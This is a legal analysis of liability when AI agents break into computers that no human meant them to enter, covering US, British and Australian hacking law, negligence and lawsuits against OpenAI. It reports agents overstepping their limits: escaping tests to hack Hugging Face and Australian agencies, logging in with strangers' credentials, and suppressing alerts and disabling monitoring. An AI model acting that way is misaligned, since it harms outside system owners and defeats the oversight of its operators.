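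The evidence favours a quick private warning, even an incomplete one, followed by details and then by publication once the victim has made its systems safe. The first message could give just the time of the access, the system and credentials involved, and a person to call. NIS2 and the European code already divide reports to regulators into similar stages, so a staged rule for notifying victims would have precedent. It would matter most in cases such as the Indian intrusions, where none of the organisations had noticed anything. It would also take little work for the kitchen firm, which has one login to describe and one wholesaler to write to.

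## Do anti-hacking laws reach a break-in that no human intended?

Anti-hacking laws probably don't reach most break-ins that no human intended. The main computer-crime laws of the United States, Britain and Australia require somebody to have intended the entry, and the operator of an AI agent can usually say that nobody did. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anyone over an unintended intrusion. An operator faces the most legal risk if it keeps running an agent after learning that the agent breaks into a particular system.

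### What the American offence requires

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to the official text on the US government's GovInfo site, its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any that affect interstate or foreign commerce, even outside the United States, so the term covers practically everything connected to the internet. A company can commit the offence because the statute defines a person to include corporations.

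Whether access is authorised depends largely on whether the system was open to the person. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money did not break the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. The kitchen firm's agent was therefore fairly safe from liability under the CFAA while it read public price pages, but not once it logged in with the contractor's password.

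Intention is the hardest element to prove. The offence originally required only that a person act "knowingly". Congress changed this to "intentionally" in 1986, and a Senate committee explained that the conduct or its result must have been the person's "conscious objective". According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Justice Department policy also tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised.

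The table applies the elements to the price list case and to the July test in which OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards. The basic offence does not require damage or loss, but both matter for the other offences and for civil claims.

| Element | Kitchen firm's agent | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Yes, at the latest when it logged in | Yes |
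| Without authorisation | Yes; the wholesaler had not given the firm an account | Yes; agents used strangers' credentials and software flaws |
| Information obtained | Price list and other customers' discounts | Credentials, private code and five datasets |
| Intention | The employee wanted only public prices | Staff ordered attacks on test software, not on Hugging Face |
| Damage | None; copying left the data intact | Probably; agents took full control of at least one server |
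| Loss | Cost of investigating the login | Cost of investigating and repairing the systems |

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That describes the conduct fairly, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds the human intention that was missing. An American company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits on the job and partly for the company's benefit, and the employee's intention counts as the company's. Many of the agents at Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. If a human employee had written such a note, a prosecutor could use it to prove intention, but no court has yet attributed an AI model's reasoning to the company that ran it.

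### Why recklessness does not fill the gap

Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA creates three further offences of causing damage, which the Act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

| Offence | Required conduct | Required state of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command | Intended the damage | 10 years |
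| (B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Was reckless about the damage | 5 years |
| (C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | None, but the access must cause both damage and loss | 1 year |

The maximums for (A) and (B) fall to one year unless the offence causes a listed harm, such as losses of at least $5,000, physical injury, or damage to ten or more computers within a year.

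Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that offence (B) could apply to a company that gives a highly capable model hacking tasks, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. Those facts might well show that the company was reckless about damage. But (B) also requires intentional access without authorisation, and disabling safeguards does not show that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. Offence (C) also requires intentional unauthorised access, though it requires no particular state of mind about the damage.

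The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove this difficulty, because both involved deliberate human acts. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disrupted computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction without proof that he had intended the damage, but he had designed the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a car owner's claim proceed over a software update that Porsche had sent deliberately, though its effects were unintended.

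Offence (A) does not mention access, and starting an agent arguably causes the transmission of commands. But the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody intended the damage, which is even harder in an accidental escape.

Prosecutors would have a slightly better argument over Anthropic's tests with Irregular, because the people running them did want Claude to break into a company, though only an invented one. They could argue that "intentionally" applies only to the access, so a mistake about whose computer it was is no defence. That reading would probably fail. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed dangerous drugs, the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove the doctors knew or intended that their prescriptions were unauthorised. The Justice Department's policy on the CFAA takes a similar approach.

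### The victim's own claim

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets a victim sue for compensation or for an order to stop the conduct. The victim has to prove only that a violation is more likely than not, whereas a prosecutor has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. But both have to prove the same elements of the violation, including intention.

The victim also has to show one of five kinds of harm. The most common is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted. The wholesaler could therefore count its bill for investigating the login. At $300 an hour, an investigator's bill would pass $5,000 in the seventeenth hour. The wholesaler probably could not count sales it lost because a competitor had seen its discounts, since its service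 was never interrupted.

Many small intrusions may leave every victim below the threshold. Suppose an agent caused 50 websites $500 each in cleanup costs. A federal prosecutor could add up losses from related conduct on different computers and count $25,000. Under the statute, only the government can do this, so a website owner who sued over a $500 loss would fall far short. A victim with a large enough loss has two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage.

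The last sentence of section 1030(g) bars suits under that subsection for the "negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware, software or firmware. If a court treats a model as software, the wholesaler probably could not sue the developer under the CFAA for training its model carelessly. The bar does not protect a company that intentionally broke in. It also does not affect negligence claims under state law, which have their own requirements.

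### Who accessed Amazon?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned an agent that did what its users asked. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional Assistant that can find and buy products. When a user asks it to shop on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed on the site. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

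Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar computer-access law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred the Assistant from Amazon, relying on the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power, a rival social network, had used Facebook with users' permission. As Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains, the court held that Power also needed Facebook's permission, and that it accessed Facebook without authorisation when it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop.

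The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI shopping assistant.

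This narrowed the use of *Power Ventures* without overturning it. The earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused mainly on whether the access was authorised. In the new case, the judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, so they did not need to decide whether it had permission. They also noted that Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, whereas Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly.

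On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case returns to the district court because the judges had decided only how likely Amazon was to succeed.

The ruling does not settle cases where nobody told the agent to enter a system. Perplexity's users had Amazon accounts and asked the Assistant to use them, but the kitchen firm's employee had no account with the wholesaler and did not ask for a login. OpenAI's July test had no separate user whom a court could treat as the one gaining access, and the agents ran on the company's own machines. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that an AI company might count as the one accessing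 a website if its servers contacted the site directly or it controlled the agent more closely.

These differences make it easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face than that Perplexity accessed Amazon, but they don't help show that OpenAI intended to do so. The Ninth Circuit did not decide the question of intent, although it came up at the hearing. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, one judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

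Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, criticises the court's emphasis on where the software runs, because many agents now work on their provider's virtual computers. Wu would instead give an agent its user's access rights whenever it is doing the user's task, unless the provider uses the session for its own purposes. This test is sensible for shopping assistants, but it would not excuse the agent in the price list case, since the employee had no right of access to pass on. Wu also argues that the required intention must be a human's, so under this test the law would still not reach a break-in that no human intended.

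### Could a court find intention anyway?

Lawyers can prove a guilty state of mind in several ways without evidence of a direct order. Each would work in some cases, but most would prove knowledge without proving an intention to enter.

**Practical certainty.** A person who blows up an aircraft to collect insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but many courts would treat their deaths as intended because they were practically certain. A similar argument might apply to an operator that knew its agent would break in. At the lowest rate that Lim and Neo measured, the chance of at least one login would be more than 99.99% in 1,000 independent cases, but only 1% on any single task. Car makers, however, know that some of their cars will kill people, and courts do not treat those deaths as intentional. In civil law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests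 limiting this kind of intention to cases where the defendant knew that a particular person, or someone in a small group, would be harmed. The Senate committee's phrase "conscious objective" suggests that the CFAA may require even more.

**Wilful blindness.** Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This might cover an operator that switched off its logs to avoid learning about break-ins. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitor on the July tests, but its staff had investigated the June alert and repaired the package store before resuming testing. That looks more like a poor investigation than an effort to avoid the truth. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so a prosecutor would still need to prove that the company intended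 the access.

**Acting through an innocent agent.** Someone who tricks a child into carrying stolen goods can be guilty of the theft, even though the child is not. Federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something that would be a crime. This principle, or treating the AI agent as a tool, is enough when a user orders a hack, but not when nobody wanted the break-in. The most difficult case is one where an employee tells an agent to "get me the wholesaler's prices, whatever it takes". A jury might infer that the employee accepted a break-in as one way to get them, especially if the employee knew that the prices were behind a login page and that the agent could hack.

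**A company's combined knowledge.** In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew when deciding whether the bank had known of a duty to report cash transactions. OpenAI might face a similar argument, because different people had seen different warning signs before the July break-in, and together these signs gave the company much more warning than any one employee may have had. But even combined, the signs do not show a plan to enter Hugging Face, and later courts have been reluctant to find that a company had a guilty intention by combining what several employees innocently knew.

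**Continuing after a warning.** Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agent broke out could say that it did not know this might happen. But knowing of a general risk does not make every later intrusion intentional, because the operator may have reasonably believed that it had fixed the cause. For example, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state cites an agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Although the new measures failed, they are evidence that OpenAI did not intend to let its agents out.

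A specific warning would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the wholesaler tells the kitchen firm that the firm's agent is logging in with a contractor's password. If the firm runs the same agent on the same task the next day and changes nothing, it knows the victim, the method and the probable result. A jury could reasonably infer that the firm now wants to get the price list that way. *Power Ventures* supports part of this argument, since ignoring Facebook's letter helped make Power liable. But Power had been accessing Facebook deliberately from the start, so the letter mattered to whether Power had permission, not to whether it intended the access.

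### British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on intention and knowledge. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the intended access is unauthorised. The offence carries up to two years in prison.

The hacker does not have to intend to access any particular computer, so one who releases a program against random targets can be guilty. This rule would not make Anthropic's tests with Irregular crimes, because the staff intended to access simulated systems that they had permission to attack. It also would not apply to the kitchen firm's employee, who expected the agent to read public pages.

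Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. As in the CFAA's offence (B), recklessness is enough only for the harm, and the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. The section treats causing an act as doing it, which might cover starting an agent, but an operator that expected the agent to stay inside its sandbox would lack that knowledge.

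A British company has traditionally committed such an offence only if someone who represented its "directing mind", such as a director, had the guilty state of mind. Parliament extended this rule to senior managers for economic crimes in 2023, and the government introduced a bill in 2025 to extend it to other offences. The wider rule helps prosecutors when a senior manager knows that an agent is breaking in and lets it continue. It does not let them establish a guilty state of mind by combining what several employees each knew.

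### Australian law and corporate culture

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system. The person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. A more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised changes to data. The person must know that the change is unauthorised and be reckless about whether it will impair a computer's security or operation.

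The Code defines two of these terms broadly. A person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, so launching an agent could be enough. A person also intends a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This puts a version of the practical-certainty argument into the statute, and would make it easier to convict an operator that ignored a specific warning. The operator must still have been aware that the access would occur, not just that it might.

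OpenAI's account of its agents in Australia shows that the restricted-data requirement would matter too. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes activity on four organisations' systems. The clearest case of unauthorised access was at Services Australia, where an agent obtained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, an agent used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to visitors' browsers. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key, and it is unclear how much of the data was meant to be public. The material agents took from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been publicly available.

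The task behind the Services Australia break-in was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI says its models were supposed to use published statistics. If so, its staff, much like the kitchen firm's employee, wanted an answer and did not order an intrusion.

Australia's rules on corporate fault give prosecutors more ways to prove it. The Code attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted an offence. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. OpenAI's training had rewarded models for getting round obstacles without penalising how they did it, which a prosecutor could present as tolerance.

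This is probably the best of the three countries' laws for prosecuting a company whose individual employees are all innocent, but the argument is uncertain. A court would have to accept that the company permitted an "offence" even though no human had the intention that normally makes the act an offence. OpenAI could also point to its repairs and to its instructions to use published data. The Code can apply to conduct overseas if the result occurs in Australia, so the location of OpenAI's servers would not by itself prevent a prosecution.

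### No known charges

Nobody had brought criminal charges over OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia by 13 October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), and no charges have become public since. The FBI had not announced an investigation as of September, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

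President Trump had already told the Justice Department in June, through Executive Order 14409, to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order affects how prosecutors spend their time but cannot remove an element of the offence. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these intrusions under the present law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use if a company tested its agents recklessly and an escaped agent caused substantial damage. Bailey has the better argument on the wording of the CFAA, unless investigators find somebody who wanted or knowingly allowed the intrusion.

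Australia's prime minister promised legal consequences, and the government is considering both law enforcement and new legislation as part of its investigation, according to The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach*. California's attorney general chose a civil lawsuit for public nuisance and unfair competition, which does not require proving a hacking offence. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the CFAA to the operators of AI agents.

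## Can those harmed make the operator pay?

A victim can sue the operator of an AI agent for negligence without proving that anyone meant to break in. The claim is strongest if the agent damaged computers or data. If it only copied files, an American court may well refuse compensation, because courts often exclude purely financial losses. No court is publicly known to have made an operator compensate an outsider for an unintended intrusion. Three American lawsuits cite the 2026 break-ins, but none appears to seek compensation for the hacked organisations.

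### A duty to strangers

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and took too little care, and that this caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The rules differ between American states. California's matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

The duty does not depend on a contract. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a driver owes care to pedestrians who are strangers. By the same principle, the kitchen firm probably owes care to the owners of websites its agent may visit.

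An operator would get little help from the rule that people generally have no duty to protect strangers from a danger somebody else created, which the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The operator started the agent itself, and the law does not treat the agent as somebody else. The operator could instead ask the court to exempt a whole class of cases from the duty of care. Under *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California judges consider, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. The operator might argue that it cannot owe care to everybody with a computer on the internet, but it decides how much of the internet its agent can reach, so it has some control over how many people it puts at risk.

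### How much care is enough?

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Under the Hand formula, a defendant should take a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a developer could isolate a hacking test for $200,000. Without isolation, there is a 5% chance that an agent will escape and cause a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, which is more than isolation costs, so a developer that skips isolation is negligent. The $10 million has to include strangers' losses, because a developer that counted only its own would spend too little on isolation.

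This calculation assumes that isolation removes the whole risk. If it does not, the cost should be compared with how much isolation reduces the expected loss.

| Situation | Expected loss that isolation avoids | Does it justify $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation removes the 5% risk entirely | $500,000 | Yes |
| Isolation cuts the risk from 5% to 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Isolation cuts the risk from 5% to 4% | $100,000 | No |
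| Monitoring has already cut the risk to 1%, and isolation removes the rest | $100,000 | No |

Isolation is worth its price only if it cuts the risk by at least two percentage points. A developer with good monitoring might therefore defend a decision not to use it, but only if its staff act on the alerts. If they let a test continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, the risk stays close to 5%.

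The formula also works for small firms. Suppose that once a year the kitchen firm's agent meets a barrier while a stranger's password is within reach, and that it uses the password in 1% to 6% of such cases, the range Lim and Neo measured for colleagues' credentials. If a login would cost the wholesaler $20,000, the expected loss is $200 to $1,200 a year. An hour's work to make the browser refuse outside passwords might cost $100, so the firm should do it. It would not have to buy a $5,000 monitoring service for this risk alone.

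Few juries do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an agent will escape. The formula is still useful because it shows what each side has to argue about: how likely the harm looked, how bad it could have been, and what it would have cost to prevent.

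An operator may also argue that its competitors took no more care than it did. Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about if the tugs had carried working radios. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The fact that other developers' agents also escaped therefore helps OpenAI only a little.

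### Each incident makes the next more foreseeable

Negligence law judges a defendant by what it knew, or should have known, at the time. Suppose an agent's escape from a test would cause $10 million in harm, and isolating the test would cost $200,000. If no agent had ever escaped and a careful developer put the risk at 1%, the expected loss would be $100,000, and the developer could reasonably decline to pay for isolation. If a similar developer then disclosed an escape and the careful estimate rose to 5%, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the same decision would be negligent.

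OpenAI had its own warnings in May and June, and other developers could learn of the danger from its announcement on 21 July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A lawyer for the next victim could quote those statements to a jury. They would be most damaging to OpenAI, but any developer that ran a similar test afterwards would have trouble claiming that an attack was a surprise.

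The earlier incident has to be reasonably similar to the later one. A kitchen firm could learn little about an agent that collects prices from a hacking test with the safeguards off. The Indian cases that CERT-In announced in October are much closer, since the agents used exposed credentials while doing research. A small firm might reply that it does not follow such announcements, but a written warning from its supplier would be harder to ignore.

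This discourages developers from publishing their failures, because doing so gives evidence to future plaintiffs. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code removes part of the problem by barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an event to prove negligence. A plaintiff therefore cannot use the controls that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack to prove that it was negligent in July. But OpenAI repaired its package store a few days before the attack, so the rule does not cover that repair, and a plaintiff could use it to show what the company already knew.

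### Causation and the victim's own mistakes

The plaintiff has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. This looks fairly easy to show in the Hugging Face case, because the agents could not have attacked without a route to the internet. In the price list case, the login would have failed if the firm had blocked outside passwords.

An operator may reply that something else intervened, such as the contractor's mistake in publishing the password. That defence works only if the event was unforeseeable, and people often leave passwords in public code. The mistake can still reduce what the operator pays, because California courts divide responsibility by percentages. If a jury found the wholesaler 20% at fault for not requiring a second proof of identity, a $20,000 award would fall to $16,000.

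Getting evidence may be a bigger obstacle than legal doctrine, because only the firm's logs connect the login to its agent. A court can order the firm to hand over the logs once a lawsuit has begun, but the wholesaler must first find out whom to sue.

### Which losses count?

American courts usually award damages for personal injury and property damage, but in negligence cases they often refuse to award them for purely financial loss. This restriction is known as the economic loss rule. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, so the court rejected their negligence claims. It was concerned that financial losses spread from business to business with no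 obvious stopping point.

Intrusions into computers fit this rule badly, because the most common losses are financial.

| Loss | Likely result of a negligence claim in California |
|---|---|
| An agent interferes with a hospital's systems and a patient is injured | The patient can recover |
| An agent wrecks a server, which the owner has to replace | The owner can recover |
| An agent deletes or corrupts data but leaves the machine working | Uncertain; courts disagree on whether data is property |
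| The wholesaler pays an investigator, who finds that nothing has changed | Doubtful |
| The wholesaler loses sales because a competitor has seen its discounts | Probably barred |
| A shop loses a day's sales because the company that hosts its website has been hacked | Almost certainly barred |

A California appeals court held in *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003) that a lost database was not a "direct physical loss". That was an insurance case, so it does not bind a court deciding a negligence claim, but an operator would cite it.

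Plaintiffs with a special relationship to the defendant are an exception. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder whose slow work on its premises had cost it business, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder knew whom a delay would hurt. An agent's victim is normally a stranger to the operator, so the exception is unlikely to apply.

Another old claim, trespass to goods, has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical e-mails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not trespass because the messages neither damaged the company's computers nor interfered with how they worked. An agent that quietly copies a file also causes no such damage or interference.

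People whose personal data an agent takes may find it easier to sue the hacked organisation than the operator. California's privacy law entitles them to roughly $100 to $800 each if a large enough business failed to take reasonable care of certain sensitive data, such as identity numbers, and somebody stole it. The hacked organisation could then have to pay compensation for an intrusion by somebody else's agent, and might not be able to recover the money by suing the operator in negligence.

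### "The AI did it" is no defence in California

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The section removes one excuse but does not make operators liable for everything their agents do. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, what it could have foreseen, and other people's fault. The kitchen firm could not tell a jury that the agent had decided on its own to log in, but it could say that it had blocked outside passwords, limited the agent to a list of sites and checked the logs, and that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent to get through. If the jury agreed, the firm would win.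 The plaintiff must still prove a loss that the law compensates, so the section does not help a wholesaler that has only lost sales.

It is less clear how the section applies to laws that require knowledge. If OpenAI argues that none of its staff knew about an intrusion, a plaintiff may say this is the forbidden defence in different words. I think the better reading is that the section stops a defendant from blaming the AI, but that the plaintiff still has to prove knowledge.

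### California's computer-access law

Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer, or cause one to be accessed, without permission. It also covers taking data without permission and introducing a "computer contaminant", such as a virus. The owner of the computer or data can sue for compensation, which includes the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything.

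That suits the wholesaler better than a negligence claim, because the statute expressly covers the investigator's bill. It also has no equivalent of the CFAA's $5,000 minimum loss. The difficulty is that the defendant must have acted "knowingly". This arguably requires less than the federal "intentionally", since somebody can know that a result is practically certain without wanting it. But the kitchen firm's employee neither knew about the login nor had much reason to expect it.

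### The three American lawsuits

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but it is not suing. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). In September, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Others have sued, and the table lists their claims, all of which OpenAI disputes.

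| | LASST v. OpenAI | People of California v. OpenAI | Florida v. OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier |
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026; injunction request on 28 September |
| Claims | Unlawful and unfair business practices, including breaches of the computer-access law | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance |
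| Main orders sought | An injunction; no damages | An injunction, an end to the nuisance, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation | A temporary ban on developing new models without independent safeguards |
| Known rulings | None | None | Only on which court should hear the case |

### May a group that was not hacked sue?

LASST says it knows of no agent that has broken into LASST's own systems, according to California Political Review. It cannot sue directly under the computer-access law, which gives that right to the owner of the computer or data. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition.

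Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the Hugging Face attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that an organisation may count such costs if it incurred them while pursuing a genuine, existing mission and they were separate from the lawsuit.

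LASST therefore has a respectable argument. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the attack diverted nobody from their usual tasks, or that the briefings were preparation for the lawsuit. Whether the argument succeeds will probably depend on staff timesheets. The group would have a harder task in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot establish its right to sue just by spending money to oppose something. California's courts do not have to follow that ruling.

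### What did OpenAI know?

LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The claim about the agents' knowledge would require a court to attribute a model's reasoning to its owner, which would be new. The claim about employees' knowledge depends on the warnings of May and June. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). No public evidence shows that anyone at the company expected the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the repair of the package store again counts against wilful blindness.

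LASST's claim of unfair practices avoids this difficulty, because a business practice can be unfair without breaking another law. California courts disagree about how to define "unfair". One test, similar to the Hand formula, weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards against hacking and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. People made these choices, so LASST can criticise them without proving what anyone knew about Hugging Face, which makes this claim look like the stronger part of the case.

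The injunction that LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI says the July attack was unintended, so the company could have the same accident again and say that it had obeyed the order. An order that required particular precautions, such as isolating hacking tests and stopping them after a serious alert, would do more to prevent another attack. OpenAI says it has already adopted some of these, and would probably argue that there is nothing left to order.

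OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" and says it has taken a series of actions in response to the attack. In a fuller reply quoted by the National Law Review (2026), the company mentions its technical report, its slower development of new models, and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

### California's own case

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes Bonta's lawsuit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, while ignoring its own policies and evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state does not have to show that it lost money, and its unfair competition claim does not depend on the hacking laws.

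To prove deception, the state will need specific promises that OpenAI broke. The July tests ran without the company's chain-of-thought monitor, which would contradict a promise to monitor all tests but not a general statement that OpenAI takes monitoring seriously. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That report is evidence of a continuing danger, but weak evidence that statements made before July were false.

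A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. Reuters reports that the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. Nuisance usually concerns a continuing condition, such as smoke from a factory, but the Hugging Face attack ended in July. The state therefore needs to show that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous, which is why it emphasises its allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

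*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other cases in the complaint. They involve RubyGems, a store of software packages; DseWiki, a German site; and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The state also alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) notes that 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed.

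Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court made paint companies pay towards removing lead paint from homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's sales of opioid painkillers. More recently, New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. California's law is fairly favourable to the state, but nobody has yet tested it in a case about an AI experiment.

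The possible penalty depends on what counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, the total would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 admitted losses of control, or $250 million if it counted 100,000 misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications.

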